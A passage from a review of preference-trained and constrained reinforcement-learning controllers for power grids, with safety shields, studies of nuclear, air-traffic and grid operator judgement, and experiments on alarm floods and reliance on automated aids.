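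On the 30-bus grid, the improvement is much larger than the variation between tests. On the 118-bus grid, expert correction lowered the rate by 1.3 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of 1.6 points without feedback. All training used a single random seed, and each finished policy ran for only ten test days. Reinforcement learning often produces quite different policies from different seeds, so a second training run could plausibly change the ranking of the methods on the 118-bus grid.

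Expert correction also made the policy more expensive than language-model scores alone, by about 10% on the small grid and 25% on the large one. That may be acceptable in return for fewer violations, but it is unclear whether the feedback contributed anything beyond caution. The instructions to the language model put safety first, and the physics reward already penalised the violations that the experiment measured. Raising those penalties might have had the same effect, but the study did not test this. The obvious alternative is a conventional optimisation program, which treats the limits as constraints and, if it finds a solution, returns one that meets them. Tu and colleagues ran such a program to produce training states but did not include it in the results.

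Tu and colleagues do not report who the experts were, how many took part or how often they intervened, so the results don't show how working operators would do in this role. They do explain why the experts were needed. When the policy trained on language-model scores alone, violations fell and then rose again several times. They attribute this to the language model sometimes underestimating how bad a heavily stressed state was. With expert correction, violations stayed lower and steadier late in training.

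The triggers for expert review compare scores with physical quantities that the simulator already calculates, so they can catch a language model that gives an overload a high score. They would probably miss a wrong score that involves something the simulator leaves out, such as a substation's tendency to fail in wet weather. Operator feedback is attractive because it can include this kind of knowledge.

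### Rankings that steer a search for grid configurations

*Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues, 2025) uses rankings to guide a search rather than to train a policy. Its program proposes topology actions that relieve congestion and uses a ranking of the first proposals to steer its search for more. An operator would then choose from the results.

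The program first finds the cheapest workable configuration. It then generates 100 alternatives that cost at most 5% more, giving the switches different random weights each time so that the configurations vary. Someone ranks the alternatives, and the program compares the top ten with the whole set. Suppose a line is open in 30% of all the alternatives but in 90% of the top ten. Opening the line probably helped make those ten good, so the program gives it a weight of 0.6, the difference between the two shares. It adds the weights calculated this way to the random ones and generates another 100 alternatives.

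Bannmüller and colleagues tested this on grids with 57 and 118 buses, each at a single moment with fixed demand, and repeated every experiment with four random seeds. They used six formulas, one at a time, in place of the operator. One formula ranked alternatives by whether they contained particular switching actions, another by the total load above 90% of line ratings, and a third by a measure of how heavily all the lines were loaded. With these three formulas, the second batch was better than the first on both grids.

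The other three formulas gave worse results. One favoured configurations that contained a particular combination of switching actions, and another favoured those that operators could reach by opening switches one at a time without trouble on the way. Both helped on the 57-bus grid, at least with some versions of the method, but not on the 118-bus grid. The last formula favoured configurations close to the normal one, with few switches changed, and it failed on both grids. The program creates variety by changing switches, so its first batch contained hardly any such configurations, and the ranking can only promote configurations that the search has already found. This failure matters because real operators may well prefer fewer switching actions.

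One of the successes is also weaker than it looks. The switching actions that the simulated expert wanted came from the lowest-cost configuration, which the program had already calculated using the cost formula. The ranking therefore steered the search back towards that configuration, whereas an operator's local knowledge would often lead to a different one.

Ranking 100 configurations is a lot to ask of an operator on shift. A smaller test used a top three chosen from ten alternatives. The typical result was slightly worse and the method did not find the best configurations from the larger test, but it still produced useful alternatives. This version seems realistic enough to try with operators.

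### Storage, heating and demand response

In their energy-storage experiment, Mu and colleagues train a policy on comparisons. The policy decides when to charge and discharge the energy store, given how much energy it holds, renewable output, demand and the market price. Its two aims are to spend little on electricity and to discharge rarely so that the equipment lasts. The learner never observes the true reward for either aim. It fits a reward model to comparisons of ten-step recordings, which are judged under different weightings of the two aims.

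A program supplied all of these comparisons by adding up the true rewards in each recording and picking the recording with the larger total. Its answers were therefore consistent and unaffected by fatigue. It also answered more questions than people could. Each round of feedback required 3,000 answers (300 pairs of recordings under ten weightings), which would take a person more than eight hours at ten seconds per answer.

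Averaged over five random seeds, the policy trained on comparisons had better average performance across all weightings than one trained directly on the true reward. Mu and colleagues suggest that comparisons guide learning more flexibly in a task with so much randomness. They may be right, but the comparisons contained no information that the true reward lacked. The result is evidence that a learner can recover a known reward from ideal answers, and perhaps learn more smoothly from the recovered version, but it can't show that people's preferences improve on a formula.

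The policy takes the weighting as an input, so a control-room operator could shift the emphasis from cost to equipment life during a difficult week without retraining it. However, the experiment did not include a grid, so it did not test whether changing the weighting could violate line or voltage limits.

*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning in Demand Response Programs* (Piccini, 2024) applies preference training to programmes that pay customers to use less electricity when the grid is overloaded. The algorithm repeatedly has a simulated customer compare possible schedules, fits a reward model to the answers and improves the policy. It performed about as well as a standard reinforcement learning method but took longer to reach that level. Actively selecting which schedules to compare reduced the number of comparisons needed.

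Liang, de Nijs and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, train a heating and cooling controller on overrides. Its reward falls when electricity is expensive and when occupants overrule it. A formula produced the overrides here too. If the controller's choice is the wrong one for comfort, the chance that the simulated occupant steps in is:

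P(override) = ((indoor temperature − 22) / 3)², up to a set maximum

At 23.5°C the chance is 25%, and at 25°C it reaches 100% unless the maximum is lower. Energy cost less with the trained controller than with an ordinary rule that heats or cools whenever somebody is home. However, the temperature was outside 19–25°C for 10.2% of occupied time with the controller, compared with 3.1% with the rule. The 10.2% is an average over many settings, including some that gave comfort little weight, so a controller tuned for comfort would presumably do better.

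Liang and colleagues also tested the controller with occupants who often did not bother to respond. Room temperatures changed only modestly, but the controller's total cost fell slightly because the cost formula counts fewer overrides as less discomfort. In a control room, the same formula would rate a controller best on the shifts when operators were too busy to correct it.

Preference learning is easier in household studies. People are the final authority on whether they feel too warm, they find out within minutes, and a mistake means an uncomfortable evening. An operator who approves a switching plan is partly predicting what the grid will do if a line fails. That prediction can be wrong, and thousands of other people bear the consequences. Good results with thermostats therefore carry over much better to an operator's preferences among acceptable plans than to judgements of system security.

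### Putting a price on violations during training

A fixed penalty weight can be too low, as in the example of the town with the wind farm. Constrained reinforcement learning instead uses a weight that is adjusted automatically, called a Lagrange multiplier. Engineers state how much violation they will tolerate, and the training program raises the weight while violations exceed that tolerance and may lower it when they fall below.

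Suppose the engineers tolerate an average excess of 1 MW in that example. Accepting all the wind saves $50 of gas per step and overloads the line by 10 MW. At a price of $4 per MW, overloading is still worthwhile, so the average excess is 10 MW and the program raises the price. Above $5, staying within the rating is cheaper and the excess drops to zero. The price settles near $5, where the two choices cost the same. A policy can then meet the constraint exactly while overloading the line by 10 MW in one step out of ten, because its average excess is 1 MW. Setting the tolerance to zero would rule out these overloads, but only for conditions that occur in training and only if training succeeds. Tu and colleagues' physics reward already used multipliers of this kind, and all of their policies still broke limits.

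Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply constrained training to topology actions in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*. They replace the hard limits with a safety cost based on the shares of lines and buses in violation, partly because a yes-or-no limit doesn't show which unsafe actions are nearly safe. In addition to the usual estimate of future reward, the program learns a safety critic, which estimates future safety cost. It penalizes the policy when that estimate exceeds a tolerated level.

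The program also uses a language model to correct actions. Every 200 training steps, it selects actions that received a low reward and prompts the model for better ones. It runs each suggestion in the simulator and adds the result to the training data, next to the original. No people took part. Correcting actions this way is safer than using a language model's scores as the reward, because the simulator calculates the reward and a bad suggestion receives a low one.

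On a 118-bus grid, a line was overloaded in 1.03% of steps with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.42% with the full method. Voltage violations occurred in 4.34% and 1.73% of steps, respectively. The full method also kept the simulated grid running for longer, with an average of 357 five-minute steps before collapse compared with 92. This is a large improvement, but the grid still collapsed after about 30 hours on average.

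On a smaller, 36-bus grid, a method that used physics rules in place of the language model had an overload rate of 0.45%, compared with 0.82% for the full method. But its runs were only half as long, and it had more voltage violations. Adding the safety critic alone to an earlier language-model method lowered both violation rates on the large grid but raised both on the small one.

The safety critic's estimate always lies between 0 and 1, but the penalty applies only when the estimate exceeds a tolerated level of 1. With the settings as printed, the penalty could never take effect. Either the paper misstates the tolerated level, or the improvement came from other parts of the method.

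Zhang and colleagues found that learning became unstable and results got worse when the language model made corrections too often or to too many actions. Human corrections could have a similar effect, although operators would be unlikely to make that many.

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) combines constrained training with human-guided corrections to control voltage in local distribution networks. The guidance mechanism identifies unsafe actions and corrects them using sensitivities, which measure how much a change at each device moves the voltage. The trained policy kept voltages more secure than the comparison methods did, and network losses stayed low. A program can calculate these corrections without a person, so the improvement may not depend on knowledge that only an operator has.

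### Blocking actions before they reach the grid

Constrained training changes which actions a policy tends to choose, while a safety layer checks each action before it is carried out. This check works the same way whether the policy was trained with a reward formula, with operator preferences or not at all.

The simplest way to enforce limits is to remove impossible actions from the policy's options. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk, 2026) does this during training through action masking. The policy cannot select actions that would open a line that is already open or push a generator beyond its rated output, so the reward needs no penalty for these actions.

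Some actions are possible but dangerous, and finding those requires a calculation. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, describes a safety layer, or shield, that performs one at every step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead with that action in place.
3. If every line stays below a threshold, the action goes ahead.
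4. If any line would exceed it, the shield vetoes the action and substitutes a cautious one.

Malik trained policies on a 14-bus grid and then tested them with a forced line outage. Each test could last at most 200 steps, and the results are averages over 20 tests:

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
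| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

In the two-level version, a policy chooses from a short list of simple actions and a separate program carries them out after the safety check. The shield roughly tripled how long the ordinary policy survived, but lines still exceeded their ratings, with the highest loading averaging 114%. The paper's appendix suggests that this is because the controller does nothing after a veto. Nobody has checked that doing nothing is safe, and it leaves a line overloaded if an outage has already overloaded it.

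The two-level policy did much better, and the shield rarely vetoed its actions. According to the appendix, the policy could only disconnect a single line or do nothing. Malik does not report how often it did nothing, which would also result in very few vetoes, so the figures do not show whether the policy learned to respond well or to do nothing.

On a larger grid not used in training, every version survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary policy without a shield. Peak loading was 88% for that policy and 87% for the two-level policy, whose shield vetoed 12 actions per test. Because no version failed, this comparison cannot show whether the shield prevents failures. The paper is also unfinished in places. It gives a threshold of 100% in the main text but 98% in the appendix, and it still contains a note about replacing the figures. The outage results are encouraging, but they need an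 independent repeat before anyone builds on them.

Malik's policies learned from a reward formula, so the results apply to preference-trained controllers only by inference. The inference is fairly strong for the shield, because its calculation does not depend on how the policy was trained, but it holds only if the policy proposes acceptable actions most of the time. Tu and colleagues' policy for the 118-bus grid broke dozens of limits in a typical hour. A shield that enforced all of those limits would probably reject nearly every action the policy proposed, leaving the fallback rule to control the grid.

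### Ranking actions inside a feasible set

A safety layer gives preferences a narrower job. Let F(s) be the feasible set, meaning all the actions that pass the safety check when the grid is in state s. Let r(s, a) be the score that a model fitted to operators' preferences gives action a in that state. The controller then chooses:

a* = the action in F(s) with the highest r(s, a)

Suppose a line is carrying 110% of its rating and the controller has four options. The check requires every line to stay at or below 100% of its rating, and it includes N-1 security.

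| Action | Highest loading now | Highest loading after the worst single loss | Preference score | Passes the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 110% | 135% | 9 | No |
| Split a busbar | 80% | 118% | 8 | No |
| Switch a line | 90% | 98% | 7 | Yes |
| Cut wind output by 30 MW | 80% | 95% | 4 | Yes |

Waiting has the highest score, perhaps because such overloads usually clear within ten minutes and operators have learned to be patient. Splitting the busbar looks excellent as long as no component fails. Neither action is in the feasible set, so the controller switches the line. It would still do so if further training raised the score for waiting from 9 to 900. If operators came to distrust switching the line and its score fell to 3, the controller would cut wind output instead, which costs more but also meets the limits.

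The definition of F(s) does not include the preference score, so feedback cannot add actions to the set. A badly fitted reward model can waste money, wear out switches or annoy the people on shift. But as long as some action passes the check, the model cannot make the controller choose one that the check predicts will cause an overload, however few comparisons the operators supplied.

Enforcing the limit also rules out some good decisions. Many lines can safely carry more than their normal rating for a short time, and on a cold, windy evening, when the air cools the line, an experienced operator may know that waiting is the best choice. The controller can't learn this from feedback. An engineer has to change the limit itself, for example by adding a short-term rating, and can then test the change separately.

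Preferences can still affect safety by influencing which states the grid reaches later. In an earlier example, a plan emptied a battery at four in the afternoon and left no charge for the evening peak. A shield that simulates one step ahead would allow this, because no line is overloaded at five past four. A controller could choose such actions all afternoon, pass every check, and have no feasible actions left at six o'clock. Simulating further ahead helps, and Malik suggests it for future work, especially for overloads that take time to develop. But each additional step needs a forecast of demand, wind and the controller's own later actions, so the check becomes less certain with each step.

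### What a safety layer misses

The shield's check relies on measurements. Suppose a meter is stuck at 80% while the line is really at 98%, and the controller proposes an action that adds 15 percentage points. The shield predicts 95% and allows the action, and the line goes to 113%. Measurement failures have contributed to real incidents. Operators sometimes notice that a reading doesn't fit with everything else on the screen, but feedback collected in a simulator with perfect meters would not capture that skill.

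The check also relies on a model of the grid. In Malik's tests, the shield made its predictions with the same simulator model that determined the outcomes. These tests can't expose a wrong line rating or a missing transformer, because the predictions and outcomes would share the mistake. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator, or cautious approximations.

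Bannmüller and colleagues' work shows how approximations can leave problems undetected. Their search uses a linear version of the power-flow equations, which ignores voltage differences and reactive power. It also checks only the final configuration, but real switches move one after another, so the grid can pass through unsafe configurations on the way to a safe one.

The check does not cover some other dangers because nobody added them to it. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained two kinds of policy on a nine-bus grid. Both received a reward for avoiding overloads, including those that would follow the loss of a line. One also received a reward for damping, which is how quickly oscillations between generators die away after a disturbance. The oscillations shrink when the damping ratio is above zero, and they shrink faster when it is higher.

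In 500 test runs, both kinds of policy almost eliminated overloads. The policy trained only on overloads did not control damping, so the final damping ratio depended mainly on how demand varied. The other policy learned to adjust generator voltages, as a system operator usually would to improve damping, and ended with much higher ratios.

In one scenario the damping ratio reached 15.4%, compared with 7.8% under a policy that acted only in response to overloads. Each swing of an oscillation is about 38% as large as the one before at 15.4% damping, and about 61% as large at 7.8%. Across 20 scenarios, the better-damped grid could also withstand a short circuit for longer before its generators fell out of step. A shield that checked only line loadings would have treated all of these operating points as equally safe.

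Operators' preferences may not fill this gap either, because damping is hard to judge from a display of flows and voltages. Someone has to calculate the damping and either add it to the check or show it to the operators.

Finally, the feasible set can be empty. After a severe outage, every available action may leave some line overloaded, so the controller has no feasible action to choose. Malik's fallback is to do nothing, which may be the worst choice while a line is overheating. Engineers could instead tell the controller to minimise the largest overload, disconnect customers in a fixed order, or raise an alarm and hand over to an operator, as one experimental grid agent does.

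When every option is bad, choosing among them is partly a matter of judgement, and operators' preferences could in principle guide the choice. But operators have had the least practice with these situations, and the safety layer no longer protects the grid from a mistaken reward model when they occur.

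## Simulator studies of expert operators and their disagreements

Simulator studies have measured how much working operators err, change their minds and disagree with each other. Most of these studies come from nuclear power and air traffic control. None trained a controller, so their relevance to preference-trained grid controllers has to be inferred.

### How operators decide under time pressure

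Experienced operators in a hurry seldom draw up a list of options and compare them. Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, describe a different process, based on the psychologist Gary Klein's research into how experts decide in real working conditions. For an overloaded line, it would go roughly like this:

1. The operator notices a few important cues, such as the flow on the line and the reserves in the area.
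2. The cues fit a familiar pattern, for example a grid that could not withstand the loss of one more line.
3. The pattern brings to mind an action that has worked before, such as lowering generation at the sending end of the line and raising it at the receiving end.
4. The operator imagines what the action will do. If nothing seems wrong, the operator carries it out and watches whether the grid responds as expected.

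If the cues don't fit a known pattern, the operator has to work out the problem, and there may not be time for that in an emergency. Greitzer and Podmore note that experienced operators can usually tell which way a flow or voltage will move, but find it very difficult to estimate by how much when the grid is in an unusual state. The operators then make small changes, watch the effect of each, and consult each other.

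Little evidence supports this account in grid control. Greitzer and Podmore applied it to a script that industry experts wrote for a training exercise, in which three operators and a coordinator reconnect a part of the grid that has been running separately. Their analysis shows that the account can describe how operators talk through a problem, but it does not measure how often real operators decide this way or how often they are right.

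If the account is correct, operators rarely compare plans on shift, so in a pairwise comparison they may recognise one plan as the usual remedy and choose it without examining the other. Correcting a single plan, or saying what could go wrong with it, is closer to their normal work and might produce better feedback.

### Fourteen crews, one emergency

The best evidence on how much trained crews differ comes from a nuclear simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) reports how 14 licensed crews from one plant handled the same accidents. The study compared what the crews did with estimates from human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task. Each crew had a shift supervisor, a reactor operator and an assistant, and crew members had worked at nuclear plants for an average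 of 21 years.

In one simulated accident, a tube breaks inside a steam generator and radioactive water leaks from the reactor side into the steam side. The crew must work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it. Every crew faced an easy version and a hard one. In the hard version, a steam pipe also broke at almost the same time, and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak failed.

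| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Fastest and slowest crew | 10 and 21 minutes | 20 and 45 minutes |
| Median | 15 minutes | About 26 minutes |
| Crews over the limit | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Average time from starting the emergency procedure to reaching the tube-rupture procedure | 7 minutes | Almost 21 minutes |
| Average time to isolate the leak after that | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

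Crews spent nearly all the extra time on diagnosis. The procedure required them to look for radiation, and most did not consider that the steam pipes had closed automatically, which kept radiation from reaching the detectors there. The remaining clue was that the water level in one steam generator kept rising. Crews also had to judge whether the reactor pressure was falling. Some mistook a slight fall for stable pressure and went to the wrong procedure. In one crew, the supervisor favoured that procedure while the reactor operator suggested the right one, and they held long, unstructured meetings before the supervisor agreed with the operator.

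The time limits reflect what the plant's trainers expect, so exceeding one does not mean that the reactor was in danger. The overall report on the study, published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, counts all 14 crews as successful in the easy version. The sample is also small. If half of the crews are late, the true share of similar crews that would be late could plausibly be between a quarter and three quarters.

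Still, these crews shared procedures and much of their training, and the NRC's report concludes that detailed procedures may not keep crews within narrow bounds. It attributes differences in performance to teamwork, communication, sense of urgency and willingness to act on knowledge when the procedure gives no clear instruction. The NRC's smaller follow-up study in the United States used four crews of five people and three scenarios.

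A crew's speed in the easy version did not reliably predict its speed in the hard one. The crew that took 45 minutes in the hard version had been slightly faster than the median in the easy one, and the only crew to exceed the limit in the easy version met it in the hard one. A utility that chose its raters by a routine test could therefore choose the wrong people for emergencies.

### Few comparable studies of grid operators

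Few grid studies have put many crews through the same emergency. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, used a realistic grid control room and repeated each scenario with and without a program that recommended actions. But they had only one participant, a research engineer with control-room experience, partly because the pandemic made operators hard to recruit. Their study therefore could not measure how much operators differ.

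Grid performance is also harder to score. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), which describes the same pilot, explains that there is no single right way to prevent a possible overload. The researchers therefore measured the time taken, the number and size of the changes, and how far the grid remained outside its limits. An operator can do well on one measure and badly on another, so any ranking of operators depends on the weight given to each measure.

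We don't know whether grid operators vary as much as the Halden crews. They may well vary more, because they rely heavily on experience where a nuclear crew would have a written procedure.

### Asking the same expert twice

Air traffic control research has directly measured how consistently one expert answers the same question. In *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) gave five experienced air traffic controllers and nine trainees a simulated conflict between two aircraft on crossing paths. Each person saw the conflict four times. The researchers hid the repetition by mirroring the map and placing unrelated scenarios in between. Either aircraft could turn left or right, so the problem had several good solutions.

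Westin and colleagues classed every participant as consistent on at least one measure, but they used several measures and a lenient threshold of three matching solutions out of four. Eleven of the 14 participants met that threshold on whether they turned an aircraft behind the other one or in front of it. Someone choosing at random would meet it 62.5% of the time, so about nine of 14 would be expected to do so by chance. More convincingly, six participants made the same choice all four times, when only about two would be expected to by chance, so some evidently had a settled strategy. The three who split evenly between the two choices were all trainees.

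The choice of which aircraft to turn looks close to random. Eight of the 14 participants turned each aircraft twice. Since the two aircraft were in equivalent positions, these participants may have had no preference, and a learner should treat their choices as weak evidence of one.

People's stated solutions also differed from what they did in the simulator. When shown a picture of the conflict afterwards, nobody explicitly proposed turning the second aircraft behind the first, although right turns of that kind had made up 34% of the simulator solutions. A learner may therefore infer different preferences from comparisons made from still pictures than from operators at work.

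An earlier experiment tested whether controllers would accept their own solutions as advice. Half of the recommendations were disguised replays of their own earlier solutions, and the rest were adequate but different solutions by other controllers. They accepted their own more often, but TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page reports that they still rejected 61 of 256 replays (23.8%).

These controllers thought the advice came from a program, so some may have rejected it because they distrusted automation. The 24% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of their inconsistency. Similarly, an operator who refuses a plan in a control room may be judging the plan or the software that proposed it. Hiding the plan's source from operators during offline training would remove much of this ambiguity.

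### Three causes of a split vote

Saravanan and colleagues proposed asking the same operators again when their answers split evenly between two plans. Repeating the question can show whether individual operators change their answers or consistently disagree with each other. If they change their answers, collecting more will help. If they consistently disagree, one side may be mistaken or both may have legitimate but different strategies, and these cases call for different responses.

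Suppose half the operators would relieve an overloaded line by switching a neighbouring line, and the other half would cut wind output. The second group may know that the switch tends to stick in wet weather, and the engineers should find this out before training on anyone's answers. Or both plans may work well, in which case the controller could use either.

Telling a mistake from a difference in strategy requires an independent check, such as an N-1 simulation of both plans. If one plan fails, its supporters were wrong about that case, if the simulation is accurate. If both pass, the operators' reasons become useful. In the study by Westin and colleagues, one participant preferred to pass behind the other aircraft because it felt safer and was easier to adjust later. Another preferred to turn both aircraft a little to "divide the delay across the two a/c."

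Legitimate strategies can still be dangerous when a learner mixes them. In that conflict, turning about 30 degrees left or right would keep the aircraft apart, but a program that imitates people by averaging their commands would fly straight ahead. A reward model avoids this mistake by choosing one option, but over a longer plan it could begin with one operator's strategy and finish with another's. For example, it might use up the reserves early, as one operator does, and then skip the steps that operator later takes to restore them.

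People may also agree on a result but disagree on how to reach it. Eight participants produced the same traffic pattern in at least three of their four attempts. Seven of them had the second aircraft pass behind the first, either by turning the second aircraft behind or by turning the first one in front. A learner that compared only commands would have found more disagreement than one that compared the resulting positions. Grid studies should record both commands and their results, since switching a line and moving generation can relieve the same overload.

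### When expertise deserves trust

Long experience does not guarantee good judgement. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) aims to reconcile Kahneman's research on biased judgement with Klein's on skilled intuition. It concludes that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

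Learning those regularities is much easier when outcomes are prompt and clear. Grid work varies a great deal in this respect:

| Task | Do similar situations recur? | Are outcomes prompt and clear? | How far to trust unaided judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding frequency and cross-border flows | Yes, on every shift | Yes, within seconds or minutes | Far |
| Relieving an ordinary overload | Often | The flow falls at once, but side effects may take hours | Fairly far |
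| Keeping enough margin for the loss of a component | Partly | Rarely, because most losses do not happen | Not far without a simulation |
| Stopping a spreading blackout | Seldom | Yes, but a career contains very few examples | Little, unless the operator has rehearsed something similar |

These ratings are inferred from the conditions, not measured in grid operators. A simple calculation shows the problem with preventive decisions. Suppose an operator often accepts a plan that would cause a blackout if one particular line failed within the hour, and the chance of that failure is 1 in 10,000. An operator who does this 100 times a year for 30 years has a 26% chance of seeing the blackout. About three in four such operators would retire believing, on good personal evidence, that the plan was safe. A more cautious colleague would pay for extra margin for the same 30 years and almost never see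 it used, so experience would support both operators' choices.

Preference feedback on routine balancing is therefore based on fairly reliable judgements, but conventional formulas already handle much of that work well. Feedback on preventing blackouts would add more if it were right, but operators have little chance during normal shifts to find out whether their judgements about it are correct.

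### Can simulators supply the missing experience?

Operators also learn from simulators, which can produce more emergencies in an afternoon than an operator would see in a career on the grid. A simulator can also show what would have happened if a line had failed, which operators almost never learn on real shifts. In principle, simulator training fills these gaps in their experience.

The Halden study gives this reply some support. The crews' home plant normally rehearsed tube ruptures twice a year, and 13 of the 14 crews handled the familiar version of this rare accident in time. Most crews said they had also trained for all the events in the hard version, though not necessarily in that combination, but half of them were late. Rehearsal seems to have carried over only partly to a new combination. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of training, because the hard version also removed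 useful readings and there was no untrained group.

The evidence for grids is weaker. Greitzer, Podmore and colleagues (2010), in *Naturalistic Decision Making for Power System Operators*, call their approach a viable framework for speeding up simulator training. They found that an analyst can identify operators' awareness and reasoning at different points in an exercise, but they did not show that trained operators make better decisions months later. Bose, Podmore and Spanel point out that blackouts today typically involve several grid operators and control centres, so they focus on training teams from neighbouring centres together, which is practice that an individual rating plans at a desk would not get.

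Operators who practice on a simulator also learn its errors. If the simulator leaves out a switch that sticks in wet weather, repeated practice could teach them to stop worrying about it. Their feedback would then agree with the safety check without adding any information.

### Choosing raters, scenarios and repeats

A utility collecting feedback should test its raters separately for each kind of task, using cases, including hard ones, where a calculation can show which plan was better. Years of service are a poor substitute for such a test, as the experienced Halden crews demonstrated. Operators who do badly on security margins may still be excellent judges of which acceptable plan is easiest to carry out, and the utility can use their feedback on that question.

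Raters should answer alone before they discuss a case. Supervisors at the Halden crews' home plant learn to let others speak first in meetings to avoid influencing them too much, and raters in a feedback session could influence each other in the same way. Recording the individual answers as well as the crew's final decision would preserve dissents like that of the reactor operator who suggested the right procedure early on.

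The scenarios should combine familiar faults in unfamiliar ways and include some misleading instrument readings. Raters should give a first answer, see its simulated consequences, and then have the chance to revise it. Revisions would show where their intuition differs from the simulator's results, and an engineer can investigate which is wrong.

Simulator studies should repeat some questions days or weeks later, altered so that operators don't recognise them. Mirroring the map worked for air traffic but would probably fail for a real grid, because operators know its substations by name and need to recognise them to use their local knowledge. Changing the date and some irrelevant loads would hide the repetition better. Records of individual operators' dispatch choices, such as those analysts in Britain have examined, can reveal differences between people, but operators seldom face exactly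 the same question twice on real shifts.

Repeating a comparison reduces random error fairly quickly. If an operator picks the better plan 80% of the time and each answer is independent, a single answer is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three answers 10% and the majority of five 6%. Repetition does not correct a lasting misjudgement, because the operator gives the same wrong answer each time.

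Operators might also benefit from seeing their own inconsistencies. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose that an AI system should show people patterns in their decisions, so that they notice their biases and how much their choices vary, but they have not measured whether this helps. A utility that repeats questions could try it with little extra effort because it already has the data, and an operator who sees two opposite answers to the same case may be able to explain what changed.

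## Experiments on alarms, trust and reliance on automation

An operator who approves a controller's proposal may have checked it carefully or just clicked because a dozen alarms were waiting, and the approval looks the same in the log either way. Experiments on alarms and automated advice have measured how much such responses depend on factors other than the proposal's merits, such as the tool's past mistakes. Few of the participants were grid operators, and none of the experiments trained a grid controller on the responses, so the consequences for training are inferences.

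### How many alarms an operator can handle

An alarm should indicate a problem that the operator needs to act on. A false alarm indicates a fault that does not exist. A nuisance alarm may be technically correct but calls for no useful action. A typical one repeats every few seconds because a measurement is hovering around its threshold. A miss is a fault that sets off no alarm. A whole alarm system can also stop producing alarms, as one did before the 2003 blackout in North America.

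In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These definitions combine the American standard ISA-18.2 with EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide. The international standard is IEC 62682.

According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three documents put the most that an operator can manage in the long run at about 12 new alarms an hour. ABB, which makes control systems, quotes stricter figures from EEMUA 191: less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Its competitor Emerson lists typical targets, along with limits beyond which a company should act:

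| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent sources | About 1–5% | Over 20% |

At the 5% limit, an operator spends 36 minutes of a 12-hour shift in an alarm flood. Those minutes probably include many of the decisions that matter most, because a serious fault sets off many alarms at once.

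These numbers are targets based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the standards committees, so they do not show how many alarms operators get. Hills (2016), an engineering thesis, compared the alarm records of two companies with all three documents. A utility that plans to train a controller on live approvals should make the same comparison with its own control room's records. It should also check the current editions, since IEC (2022) is the second edition of the international standard and EEMUA (2024) is the fourth edition of the guide.

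### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an alarm catches 95% of faults and goes off in 5% of the intervals that have no fault, and faults occur in 1% of intervals. In 10,000 intervals, the alarm catches 95 of the 100 faults and also goes off in 495 of the 9,900 intervals without a fault. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, signal a real fault. Silence is far more trustworthy, because only 5 of the 9,410 silent intervals contain a fault.

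Catching every fault would raise the share of alarms that are right from 16% to only 17%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. Intervals without faults are so common that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

An operator who dismisses these alarms without checking them is right 84% of the time, which may be sensible when each check takes several minutes. But a learner that treats every dismissal as a judgement that no action was needed would collect 590 such labels, and the 95 wrong ones would cover nearly all the faults in the period.

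The same arithmetic applies to a controller's proposals. If 99% of them are good, an operator who approves everything unchecked is almost always right, but the approvals contain no information about the other 1%.

### False alarms, misses and wrong answers

Human-factors researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it goes off, and reliance means attending to other work when it is silent. A sensible operator would be cautious about acting on the alarm in the example but would rely heavily on its silence.

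Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how an automated aid's errors affect compliance and reliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, a failure that occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. A quarter of the students had no aid. The others heard spoken alerts from one of three aids. One was always right, one gave 32 false alarms, and one missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty aids were right 60% of the time, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

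| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students confirmed a correct alert | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Response time after a correct alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Students agreed with a correct silence | 93% | 92% | 82% |
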